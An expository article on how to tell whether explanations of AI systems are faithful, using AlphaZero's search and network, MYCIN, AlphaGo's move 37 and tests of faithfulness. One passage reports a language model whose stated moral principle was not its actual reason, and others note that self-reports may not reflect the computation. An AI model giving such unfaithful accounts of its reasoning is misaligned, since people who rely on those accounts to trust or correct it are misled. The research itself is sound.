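# Faithful explanations of self-taught AI systems

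## Self-taught systems and what a faithful explanation is

A self-taught AI system learns its behaviour from self-play or from reward, without human examples or strategies written by people. In self-play, a system generates its own training data by playing against copies of itself. A reward is a number that scores how an attempt turned out. Such systems play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any person, and people who study their games, or who have to rely on similar systems elsewhere, want to know why the systems make the choices they do. A grandmaster can annotate a move, and a language model can write a fluent explanation of it in seconds, but it is much harder to find out whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the computation that produced the output.

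This difficulty arises with any large neural network, but it is greater with self-taught systems. Nobody taught them reasons for their moves, so there is no teacher or textbook to consult about why they play as they do.

### How AlphaZero learns

The standard example is AlphaZero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind built to learn chess, shogi and Go by a single method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. Its central component is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the parameters, start out random. The network takes a board position and computes two outputs. The policy, p, gives a probability for each move. The value, v, forecasts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win).

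AlphaZero chooses each move by running a tree search, rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. The search tries out continuations under the network's guidance. Each trial, or simulation, starts from the current position and follows a path of moves, chosen by a formula that weighs three factors and favours moves with a high policy probability, few earlier visits and a good average value so far. When the path reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the averages of the moves along the path. In training, the search runs 800 simulations per move. The share of visits that each available move has received then forms a second set of probabilities, π, and AlphaZero chooses its move from π.

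A training game is AlphaZero playing both sides in this way to the end, when the rules fix the result z as −1, 0 or +1. Every position from the game then becomes a training example, and the parameters θ shift so as to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The second grows as the policy departs from what the search chose, and the third penalizes large parameters. Suppose the network forecast 0.2 for a position and the side to move went on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training pushes the forecast up. Suppose also that there were only two moves to consider, that the policy gave them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and that the search gave them 0.8 and 0.2 of its visits. The second term is then about 1.03. A policy that matched the search exactly would reduce it to 0.50, the minimum for that π.

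The improved network then guides the next round of searches. Because a search that looks ahead usually picks better moves than the policy alone, the network always has slightly better play to learn from. For chess, DeepMind ran 700,000 such updates on 44 million games, which took nine hours on several thousand specialised chips. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 computer chess championship, after four hours, and the finished system lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish.

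The formula compares two outputs with two targets and has no term for reasons. Any internal arithmetic that brings the outputs equally close to the targets scores equally well, whether or not it resembles how a chess player would think about the position.

### What people supplied

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero had no domain knowledge except the rules, and they specify exactly what this covers. The network's inputs and outputs are stacks of grids shaped like the board. The search uses the full rules to generate positions, detect the end of a game and score it. The rules also determine how the input encodes details such as castling rights and repeated positions. The typical number of legal moves in each game sets the amount of random noise that keeps self-play varied. Chess and shogi games that run too long count as draws. Besides this domain knowledge, engineers chose the general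 parts of the system, such as the network's architecture, the learning rate and the number of simulations. People also decided that the reward would be only the result of the game.

AlphaZero's designers left out more chess knowledge than they supplied. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played scored a position by adding up terms that experts had devised for material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and many other features, each with a tuned weight. It also had an opening book and a set of endgame tables. AlphaZero had none of these and learned without human games, yet it arrived at all twelve of the openings that people play most often. This agreement on moves is striking, but it is weak evidence that AlphaZero chooses them for the same reasons people do. A player who opens with the Queen's Gambit can explain what the pawn offer is for, but that explanation doesn't become true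 of AlphaZero just because it plays the same move.

### A program that could print its rules

Explaining a program's output was once simpler. MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, drew conclusions by applying if-then rules that its builders had obtained from specialists. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language Lisp, and the group then saw that the same rule in English would help a doctor. The command became WHY, and a companion command, HOW, followed.

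*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample consultation with MYCIN. When the program asks whether the patient picked up the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY, and MYCIN answers with its Rule 37. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. If the physician types HOW about one of those premises, MYCIN shows the rule that established it or reminds the physician that they supplied the fact. MYCIN could do this because it recorded every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, with the reason for each failure.

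Such an explanation is almost guaranteed to be faithful, because its English text is a translation of the rule the program ran. But William Clancey, who tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program, reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that some of the program's behaviour did not come from any rule. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in, and often this was the only reason it asked one question before another.

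Clancey's better-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print that rule whenever it applied it, but could not explain why the rule was correct, because the reasons (the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth) were not in the program. Clancey adds that physicians who followed rules of this kind very often could not explain why they were correct either. So MYCIN could give a true account of how it reached its advice but no justification, meaning an argument that the advice was good.

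AlphaZero is roughly the reverse case, with plenty of good arguments for its moves but no written rule to print. A

 full printout of its arithmetic would be perfectly accurate, but no one could read it. In the chess network that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examine in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, each of twenty layers produces 16,384 numbers for a single position, and the search calls the network repeatedly before every move. Any shorter account has to leave out most of this arithmetic, which makes it possible for the account to be wrong.

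### Faithful, plausible, justified

A very simple endgame is enough to distinguish the three notions. White has a king on e6 and a pawn on e5, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. Suppose AlphaZero moves its king to d6.

The move wins, and an endgame table proves it. Programmers built the table by working backwards from checkmate through every position with this few pieces, and it shows that Black has no defence. This proof fully justifies the move, but it is false as an explanation of why AlphaZero played it, because AlphaZero does not use endgame tables, though they are a standard tool in computer chess.

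A chess teacher would instead say that a king on the sixth rank in front of its pawn wins no matter whose turn it is, unless the pawn is on the edge of the board, and that White's king only has to step aside to let the pawn through. This explanation is also sound, and most players will find it more convincing than a table. It is plausible, meaning that people are inclined to accept it, but we can't tell from the board whether it is faithful. The network may compute something equivalent to the teacher's rule, and the move may depend on it. Or the policy may already have given king to d6 a high probability in positions like this for reasons that correspond to no rule, or the search may have found that the pawn becomes a queen a few moves later and given the move more visits as a result.

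An explanation can be plausible without a sound argument. A beginner may be satisfied to hear that the king moves to d6 to protect the pawn. The king does protect it from there, but it protected the pawn just as well from e6. The statement that king to d6 received the most visits in the search is faithful within its limited scope, but a chess player learns almost nothing from it.

Middlegame positions come without a proof, which makes it harder to separate the system's computation from people's interpretation of it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) discusses a position where most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1. The paper gives part of the search, an eight-move line that leaves White better, and adds that the idea is to regroup the pieces on the queenside. The line comes from AlphaZero's computation, while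 the idea is how strong human players interpreted the line. Their interpretation may well be right, but it needs separate evidence before anyone treats it as a description of what the system computed.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing software, did much to popularize the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a network like AlphaZero, "computation" is a safer word than "reasoning" because it leaves open whether what the network does counts as reasoning. The paper's main example is a text generator added to a model and trained on explanations written by people. The generator learns to produce what a person would say, but nothing ensures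 that its output reflects how the model reached its decision. The paper also imagines a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because an obviously poor one would at least make the judge cautious.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. This seems right about inspection, but experiments on the model could still test faithfulness. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation is an approximation, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to establish how faithful an explanation is, for which model and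 on which inputs.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is for. The MYCIN retrospective lists understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as reasons to build explanations into a program. Debugging requires a faithful explanation, because changing a mechanism the program didn't use won't fix the error. A plausible explanation can be enough to persuade someone. MYCIN's builders could use the same printout for both purposes. For a self-taught network, the two purposes can require different explanations, and the persuasive one is usually much easier to produce.

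### Move 37

The best-known case in which people wanted an explanation and had no human one available came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone just beneath a lone white one elsewhere. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Cade Metz's report for Wired that the commentators could not even begin to evaluate the move. It also quotes the European champion Fan Hui: "It's not a human move." DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls that professionals at first thought it was a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

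The stone's usefulness a hundred moves later justifies move 37 but does not explain it, though it is often treated as an explanation. Nobody could have given that justification at the time. Hassabis speaks of incredible foresight, but the stone's later usefulness does not establish that the computation at move 37 had anything to do with that later position. A stone may be well placed for general reasons and turn out to matter in a particular way that no search had found.

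Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of anyone using the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, writing for Google Arts & Culture, explains that this much-quoted figure came from AlphaGo's own calculation of how likely a player was to select the move. The figure deserves more attention than the commentary because the system itself produced it, but it measures how unusual the move was, not why AlphaGo played it anyway.

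The figure also shows that AlphaGo was not strictly self-taught. It could estimate what a human player would do because it had learned from thousands of expert games before it learned from playing against itself. AlphaZero's policy instead predicts the choices of AlphaZero's own search, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 from it would not indicate how likely a person was to play the move.

### Degrees of human influence

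AlphaZero, which gets one number as its reward at the end of each game, stands near one end of a range of self-taught systems. A little further along are agents that learn from a reward someone designed in more detail. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, dates to 2013 the arrival of a simple network that learned Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen, with no examples of human play. However, the network learned to raise the game's score, and the game's designers had decided which events earn points. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares, is similar. Researchers commonly reward an agent for each box that reaches a square as well as for finishing the level, which already breaks the task into steps that make sense to a person.

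Language models are the least self-taught of these systems, since at most they are self-taught in what they learn from reward. Developers first train them to predict enormous quantities of human text, then train them further, partly by rewarding correct or well-liked answers. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned its style of working through problems from reward alone, started from a model trained on human writing.

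These differences change how strong a given piece of evidence is. McGrath and colleagues point out that earlier discoveries of human-like concepts inside neural networks came from networks trained only on human data, so the concepts might have come from that data. AlphaZero learned without human games, so if something like king safety turns up inside its network, it came from the demands of the game. With a language model, the risk is mistaking a familiar phrase for the actual reason behind a move. The model has been trained on many chess books that mention king safety, and it would be just as likely to write that it castled for king safety if that had played no part in the choice.

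### Where explanations come from

Explanations of these systems come from study of the internals, from post-hoc methods, or from the system's own self-report.

Studying a network's internals starts with its activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A concept is a property of a situation, such as king safety or the possession of both bishops, that may be represented in those activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to the input or the activations to see how the output changes. Interventions are needed because a network can contain information about a concept without its move depending on it. McGrath and colleagues say that their search for chess concepts in AlphaZero measures correlation and does not establish causation. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, therefore separates the stages of locating a concept, verifying that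 it influences behaviour, and translating it into a form people can understand. An explanation can fail at the last stage after passing the first two.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished system. The method might highlight the input squares that seem to matter, fit a simpler model that imitates the network's choices, or have another model write a commentary. Usage varies, and McGrath and colleagues also apply the term to their own work on AlphaZero's activations. They note that post-hoc explanations may lack fidelity compared with a model that is interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "interpretable by design" needs the same testing as any other.

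A self-report is a system's own explanation of its output. AlphaZero cannot give one because it outputs only a policy and a value. Language models can, and many also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the answer. Such text has no special authority just because it comes from the system itself. A self-report is another output of the same network, and the computation that produced the explanation may have had no access to the computation that determined the answer.

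## Deciding what is to be explained

The question "why did AlphaZero play this move?" can be about the search that picked the move, the network that guided the search, or the training that produced the network. An explanation can be faithful to one of these but omit or misdescribe another, so we need to know which one it is meant to explain before we can judge whether it is faithful. For example, "the policy favoured this move because it shelters the king" may describe the network correctly even in a game where the search picked a different move.

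### How the search arrives at a move

AlphaZero takes its search method, Monte Carlo tree search, from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came just before it. The search builds a tree of positions joined by moves, with the current position at the root. For each move, it stores the probability P that the policy gave the move, the number n of simulations that have gone through it, and the average Q of the values those simulations returned.

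A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest score on

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where N is the number of simulations that have already chosen a move from that position, and c is a constant that the engineers set. Everything after Q is a bonus that shrinks as n rises, so a high P counts for a great deal early on and for less and less later.

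Eventually the path reaches a position with no entries for its moves. The search expands the tree by adding an entry for each legal move, and evaluates the position by running the network on it once. The network's policy output gives P for each new move, and its value output, v, is the evaluation. The search then backs v up the path. At each move, it adds one to n and updates the average Q to include v, counted from the point of view of the player making that move.

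When the simulations run out in match play, AlphaZero plays the root move with the most visits (the highest n), as Silver and colleagues specify. This final choice does not directly use Q or the selection formula.

The difference matters in a small example. Suppose White has three legal moves, the search has run 100 simulations, and c is 1.5.

| Move | P | Q | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
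| A | 0.6 | 0.10 | 70 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The bonus for A, for instance, is 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 71. B has the highest score, so the next simulation will go to B. But if the search stopped now, AlphaZero would play A because A has the most visits, 70 of the 100. A got many of those visits because the policy initially gave it twice B's probability. "It played A because A had the best forecast" would be false, since B's average is higher by 0.15. Figures like these can arise when B's average has only recently risen, perhaps because the search found a strong continuation several moves down.

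If the averages stayed the same, the next 46 simulations would all go to B, and B would overtake A. So the system chose A partly because the search stopped when it did, a reason no chess commentary would mention.

In training games, AlphaZero picks each move at random, with probability proportional to its visits, though in the training run that McGrath and colleagues describe it does so only for the first thirty plies (a ply is one player's move). With the figures above, it would play B in a quarter of such games. If someone asked why it had preferred B to A in one of them, the correct answer would be that it drew B at random.

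### What the search record settles

A complete record of the search is a literal trace of how AlphaZero chose its move, like MYCIN's list of rules, but it is far too long to read. In its matches against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and had a minute for each move, or nearly five million positions per move. It also keeps the part of the search tree below the move it plays, so some visits recorded for one move may come from the search for an earlier move.

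The usual summary of a search is the principal variation, the line of best play for both sides, found by following the most visited move at each step. Schut and colleagues gave grandmasters lines from the search as explanations because that format was familiar to them. But the format can mislead, because the principal variation is only part of the basis for AlphaZero's evaluation of a move. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played assumed best play from both sides and scored a move by the evaluation at the end of that line, so the line was the basis of the score. AlphaZero instead averages the evaluations of all the positions it has visited below a move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging is a strength because the network's errors tend to cancel, whereas Stockfish's method passes the largest error up to the root of the search.

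A program can write explanations directly from the stored numbers. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) does this with fixed rules and sentence templates in Ludii, a system with over 1,400 games. The searches evaluate positions by playing simulated games and have no trained network, so they are not self-taught systems, but they still show the mismatch between forecast and choice. In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, after 24,465 simulations, the program picked a move with an estimated 54.04% chance of winning, although another move's estimate was 0.02 points higher. The printed explanation correctly states that the program did not choose by win probability and that the other move had fewer visits.

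An example from Gomoku, in which players try to line up five stones, is more extreme. The program chose a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, although 95 of the 221 available moves had higher estimates, one of them 100%. An estimate of 100% in an undecided position probably rests on a handful of simulations. The explanation instead gives another statistic, which pools a move's results from whenever it occurred in the simulated games, and on which the move estimated at 100% did 2.94% worse. This statistic may well have influenced the choice, but Kowalski and colleagues do not report how many simulations tried that move, so a reader can't tell how much the choice was due to the statistic and how much to a lack of trials. The explanation could therefore contain only true figures and still present the wrong one as decisive.

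### What the record leaves to the network

When a search uses no network, its record covers nearly everything that went into the choice. In AlphaZero, the record includes the network's outputs, P and v, only as finished numbers. It can show that A began with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.3, and that this steered visits towards A, but not why the network computed those two figures. A longer search doesn't help, because every new position adds another set of network outputs to explain.

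McGrath and colleagues study AlphaZero's network without the search, in order to capture what they call the "intuitive" aspect of play. They note that without search, AlphaZero's behaviour is just its policy. Such work could establish, for example, that the network gives A a high probability because A keeps the king safe. That would explain the 0.6, but it would help explain the move only insofar as the 0.6 led the search to visit A. If the search had run for another 46 simulations and switched to B, the explanation would still account for the network's preference for A, but AlphaZero would not have acted on that preference.

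For this reason, the same sentence can need different evidence depending on the setting. If AlphaZero is playing without search, "King safety decided it" is a claim about the network alone. If it is playing with search, the claim also needs evidence that the network's preference survived the search. One could, for example, rerun the search with the probabilities of A and B swapped and check whether it still chooses A.

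### "It was rewarded for such moves"

AlphaZero's policy learns from the share of visits that the search gives each move. The result of the game trains only the value, and it counts every position in a won game as won, even one where the winner has just blundered. So the common explanation of a trained system's behaviour, that it was rewarded for behaving that way, is wrong as it stands for AlphaZero.

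Suppose the search in the example came from a training game and ended after 100 simulations. The targets for A, B and C would be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The network's own figures were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, leaving aside the random noise that training adds to P. Training would therefore raise the network's figure for A and lower its figure for B, even though B had the better average, whether White won or lost the game.

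A more accurate version is that the policy favours A because searches in earlier games, guided by earlier versions of the network, gave many visits to similar moves in similar positions. Game results affect the policy indirectly, by training the value, which affects where the visits go. This version is true almost by construction, so it explains little. What counts as "similar" depends on which features of a position the network has learned to treat alike, so we would still have to explain the network. The original phrase fits some other systems better, because many reinforcement-learning methods directly raise the probability of an action when a high reward follows it. Even then, the reward may have come for reasons unrelated to the action.

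Comparing saved copies of a network can at least show when a preference appeared. Schut and colleagues compared the final AlphaZero with a somewhat weaker version from earlier in training, and collected 3,974 positions, from 1,308 games, where the two preferred different moves. Training between the two versions changed the preferred move in each of these positions, but the comparison doesn't show which training games caused the change.

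The training objective can also explain why a preference is missing. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero sometimes wins slowly where grandmasters would simplify and finish the game, and point out that the loss formula has no term for winning quickly. This is a good explanation, though slightly too strong if it is meant to cover all of training. In the run that McGrath and colleagues describe, games were limited to 512 plies and overlong games counted as draws, so a win that needed more than 512 plies would have earned only a draw. Within that limit, though, nothing in the objective favours winning in 60 moves over winning in 100.

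Their other example is a drawn position in which AlphaZero, playing Black, pushes a pawn to g4 and forces the draw at once. A grandmaster in the study objected that nobody would play this in practice, since a move such as queen to d2 runs no risk and gives White a chance to go wrong. Schut and colleagues reply, in effect, that AlphaZero learned to forecast results against an equally strong opponent, which gives it no basis for choosing one drawing move over another. This explains why AlphaZero did not keep the game going in case White made a mistake, but not why it chose g4, since by the same argument queen to d2 was just as good. The reason for g4 must lie in the network's outputs and the search visits that followed.

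### Naming the move it beat

The grandmaster had a particular alternative in mind, as people usually do when they ask "why". They ask why AlphaZero played A because they expected another move, and the right answer depends on which move they expected. In the worked example, "because its average forecast was higher" partly explains why A came out ahead of C, but it is false as an explanation of why A came out ahead of B, because B had the higher average. If an explanation doesn't state the alternative, the false claim can replace the true one without anyone noticing.

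A system may choose arbitrarily between two lines of play that are about equally good, which leaves no interesting difference to explain. To rule this out when they extract concepts by comparing the line AlphaZero chose with a worse one, Schut and colleagues require a gap of at least 0.20 in estimated value, a gap of 10% in visits, or both. A similar threshold would be a sensible precaution for anyone writing commentary, since a gap of 0.02 points in Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe does not need a strategic explanation.

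Another difficulty arises when the search has barely explored the alternative. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model answers questions about a saved search tree. If the tree has too little data on the move in question, the system runs extra simulations from that point before answering. This is a reasonable way to find out what would have happened after the other move, but the new figures did not exist when the search made its choice, so they cannot be part of why it chose as it did. If the extra simulations show that the other move loses, that justifies avoiding it. The faithful answer to "why not that move?" is still that the search gave it few visits, because its P and Q kept it from getting more.

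Lu and colleagues tested the system on FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent crosses slippery ice and tries to avoid holes. Their sample answer, written by the language model, explains the agent's move left by its average value, which was the highest at −0.733, against −0.761 for right and −0.789 for down. This is the reason only if the search makes its final choice by average value. Under AlphaZero's rule, the statement about average value would be true but would not explain the choice. The answer also gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. Moving left carried a risk of 58.4%, so if the first figure is right, down was safer and the answer's objection to it fails. By the paper's own check, 15 of 21 answers mentioned all the required evidence, but a check for mentions would not catch a contradiction like this.

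A testable claim about an AI system specifies which part of the system it describes and what alternative is being compared. A claim about AlphaZero's search might be, "After 100 simulations AlphaZero played A rather than B because A had 70 visits to B's 25, although B had the higher average." The search record is enough to confirm this. A claim about the network might be, "The policy gave A twice the probability of B because A keeps the king safer." The record can confirm only the two probabilities, so testing the reason requires experiments on the network. A claim about training might be, "The policy came to favour A over B because earlier searches gave moves like A more visits." The evidence would have to come from the training games or from retraining without some of them. "A keeps White's king safer than B" includes an alternative but no part of AlphaZero. It is a claim about chess, and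 a strong player could settle it without looking at the program.

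## Choosing a test of faithfulness

Someone might claim that AlphaZero's policy gave move A twice the probability of move B because A keeps the king safer. One could test this claim by checking whether it predicts the policy's behaviour in other positions, or by exposing the king and seeing whether the preference for A disappears. One could also keep the position the same and alter the activations that seem to represent king safety, or try the method that produced the claim on a program whose workings are already known. These experiments test different things, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

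### The main tests

A prediction test measures whether an explanation of one output helps someone predict others. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets it out in two steps. A judge P, often a language model, receives an input x, the system's output y and a changed input x′, and predicts the output for x′. The judge then predicts again with the explanation e:

without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

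with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation gets credit only for the improvement. Checking only that an explanation never contradicts the system's behaviour would be easier, but "AlphaZero plays moves that improve its position" would pass that check without predicting anything. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that such degenerate solutions can satisfy a consistency score. They add that an explanation has to be simpler than the system, or it merely restates the system.

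A prediction test can refute an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma given to the language model GPT-5.2, in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so the principle cannot have been the whole reason. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because different computations can give the same outputs on every input tested.

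Removal tests change the input itself. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a US Food and Drug Administration proposal for assessing medical AI, describes two versions. Single deletion removes one feature at a time, and removing the feature that the explanation ranks highest should change the output most. Incremental deletion removes features one after another in ranked order. Both are easy to run because they need only the system's inputs and outputs, but removing a chess piece can change several features of the position at once. Taking away the rook that guards White's king exposes the king and also leaves White a rook down. If the policy then abandons A, the preference depended on the rook, though perhaps not for the reason in the explanation.

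Changing the activations that seem to represent king safety avoids this problem because every piece stays where it is. It also tests the computation more directly, but it can disturb whatever else those activations encode. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) measures how serious this can be. The researchers found a direction in a language model's activations that encoded which cue a prompt contained, and erased it to see whether the model's explanation changed. They then did the same with a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels, which should have encoded nothing about the cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing this second direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, with edits of similar size. Without this control, the researchers could have mistaken the whole effect for evidence about the cue.

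The remaining test applies an explanation method to a system whose workings are known. Lago and colleagues describe a "white box check", which compares the method's output with the real rules of a transparent model such as a decision tree. For chess, the model could be an older version of Stockfish, which has hand-written terms for king safety and mobility. If a method misdescribes a program we understand, we have little reason to trust it on one we don't. Success shows that the method can find mechanisms like those in the test program, but a network trained by self-play may contain other kinds.

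Known systems are also useful for checking the other tests. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for tests of circuits, which are sets of network components and connections that supposedly produce the network's answers. The usual test keeps the circuit, replaces the signals from everything outside it, and scores how closely the outputs match the full network's. For each of ten small networks with known mechanisms, Geng and colleagues paired the known circuit with altered circuits of the same size, then checked on fresh inputs which circuit in each pair reproduced the network's answers more often.

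The results depended heavily on the replacement signals. With signals from other inputs, the worse circuit scored higher in at most 9.3% of these pairs on any task, with an average loss of less than half a percentage point in agreement with the network's answers. With zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of pairs on one task, and the average loss was 61 points. A component may never receive a zero in normal operation, so a circuit can score well because it copes with unusual conditions. Signals from real inputs are safer but don't eliminate the problem. Among circuits that four automatic methods found in ordinary language models, the worse one still scored higher in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs. The check on fresh inputs also replaced signals, so "worse" here means worse at reproducing the network's behaviour under one fixed procedure, which doesn't establish the true mechanism.

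### Why tests disagree

Some of this disagreement is error, but some of it would remain if every test ran perfectly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, account for it by writing many tests in one form, which they call a faithfulness functional:

Faith(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here ν specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original. The rule ℓ assesses each comparison ω using the system's score for the output in question (such as the policy's probability for A) before and after the change. Then 𝒜 combines these assessments into one number, usually by averaging them.

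Two common tests differ in the first two components. *Comprehensiveness* deletes the features that the explanation names and counts a large drop in the score as good. *Sufficiency* deletes all the other features and counts a large drop as bad. A third test, *infidelity*, treats the explanation as a list of numbers that predict changes in the score, and averages the squared errors of those predictions. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this way and sort them into three families. In the first, the explanation's numbers should match or track the changes in the score. In the second, disturbing the important features should change the score. In the third, the important features should keep the score high by themselves, or disturbing the other features should leave the score unchanged.

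They also construct a case where the three tests disagree completely. A model has four input features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign importance values to the features, and the last two tests use each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

| Importance values | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Drop when only these two remain (low is good) | Drop when these two go (high is good) |
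|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test. The top one exactly predicts the loss from removing any single feature, yet features 1 and 2 alone support a score of only 1 out of 20. This can happen because the features work together, so the loss from removing one is weak evidence of what it can do alone.

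The same ambiguity affects the explanation "the policy preferred A because A keeps the king safer". It could mean that the policy would no longer prefer A if A exposed the king, or that king safety is enough for the policy to favour a move like A whatever else is on the board. The first, weaker claim could easily be true without the second.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these tests all treat a faithful explanation as one that is accurate about the model's behaviour, but differ on what the explanation is supposed to assert. The choice between them therefore has to depend on how the explanation will be used. Their case study is the notice in which American lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit. They examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that takes the difference in risk score between the applicant and an approved reference profile and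 divides it among the applicant's shortcomings. The purpose of the notice supports using a reference profile close to the approval threshold, but doesn't settle how to treat shortcomings that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the risk score only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points to each of the first two, so a notice with room for two reasons omits both, although correcting either one would lower the score by 4, more than correcting any other shortcoming.

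The framework covers explanations that list or weight input features, and tests that change only the input. It does not cover interventions on activations, but the choice between zeros and real signals in Geng and colleagues' experiment is also a choice of comparisons. Someone with eight tests to choose from can usually find one that their explanation passes, so it is much safer to write down the exact claim and the test before running anything.

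### Good moves are easy to predict

Even a well-chosen prediction test has a serious confound when the system is strong. A strong system usually plays good moves, so a sound argument for a good move will usually predict the system's choice, even if the system didn't use that argument. These false explanations predict more accurately as the system improves. For example, the endgame-table proof that king to d6 wins would have predicted AlphaZero's move, though AlphaZero doesn't consult endgame tables.

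Here is an invented example. A strong chess player reads explanations of a system's play and then predicts its moves in 100 new positions, getting 80 right. This looks like impressive support for the explanations until the same judge makes the predictions without them and gets 78. The explanations have added 2. Mayne and colleagues divide such a gain by the largest gain possible, which here gives

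(0.80 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.09

so the explanations closed about 9% of the gap. Even that may be luck. If they corrected two predictions and spoiled none, and each change was as likely to hurt as to help, this would happen one time in four. A judge who sees every position twice may also improve just from the second look, so half the judges should start with the explanations, or separate groups should do the two halves.

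The explanations may be true despite the small gain. Perhaps the system favours safe kings, and the judge knew enough chess to expect it. A true explanation that adds nothing to what the judge already knows gets the same score as an irrelevant one.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found the same confound when language models judged explanations of text classifiers. Some judges received only the task and the names of the categories, with no explanation or example of the classifier's behaviour. They still predicted more than 70% of its outputs on several datasets, even though the classifier was wrong on half of the test set. A judge that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%, so these judges must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed little. For a classifier that identified people's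 professions from their biographies, one method listed dentistry and teeth as evidence for "dentist", and another listed professors and scholarship as evidence against it. On average, the judges did equally well with either method.

### Controls

The remedy depends on what else could have produced a good score. If the judge could have guessed the output, the test needs a baseline in which the judge predicts without the explanation. Hase and colleagues introduced this correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), along with one for explanations that give away the answer, such as "The rook goes to h5 to win a pawn", which lets anyone predict the rook's move. Their method sorts cases by whether the judge can name the output from the explanation alone, measures the gain over the baseline within each group, and gives the groups equal weight. Disguising the answers is not enough. When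 Poché and colleagues replaced category names with labels such as "Class_0", an explanation that only revealed which label stood for "surgeon" beat every real method.

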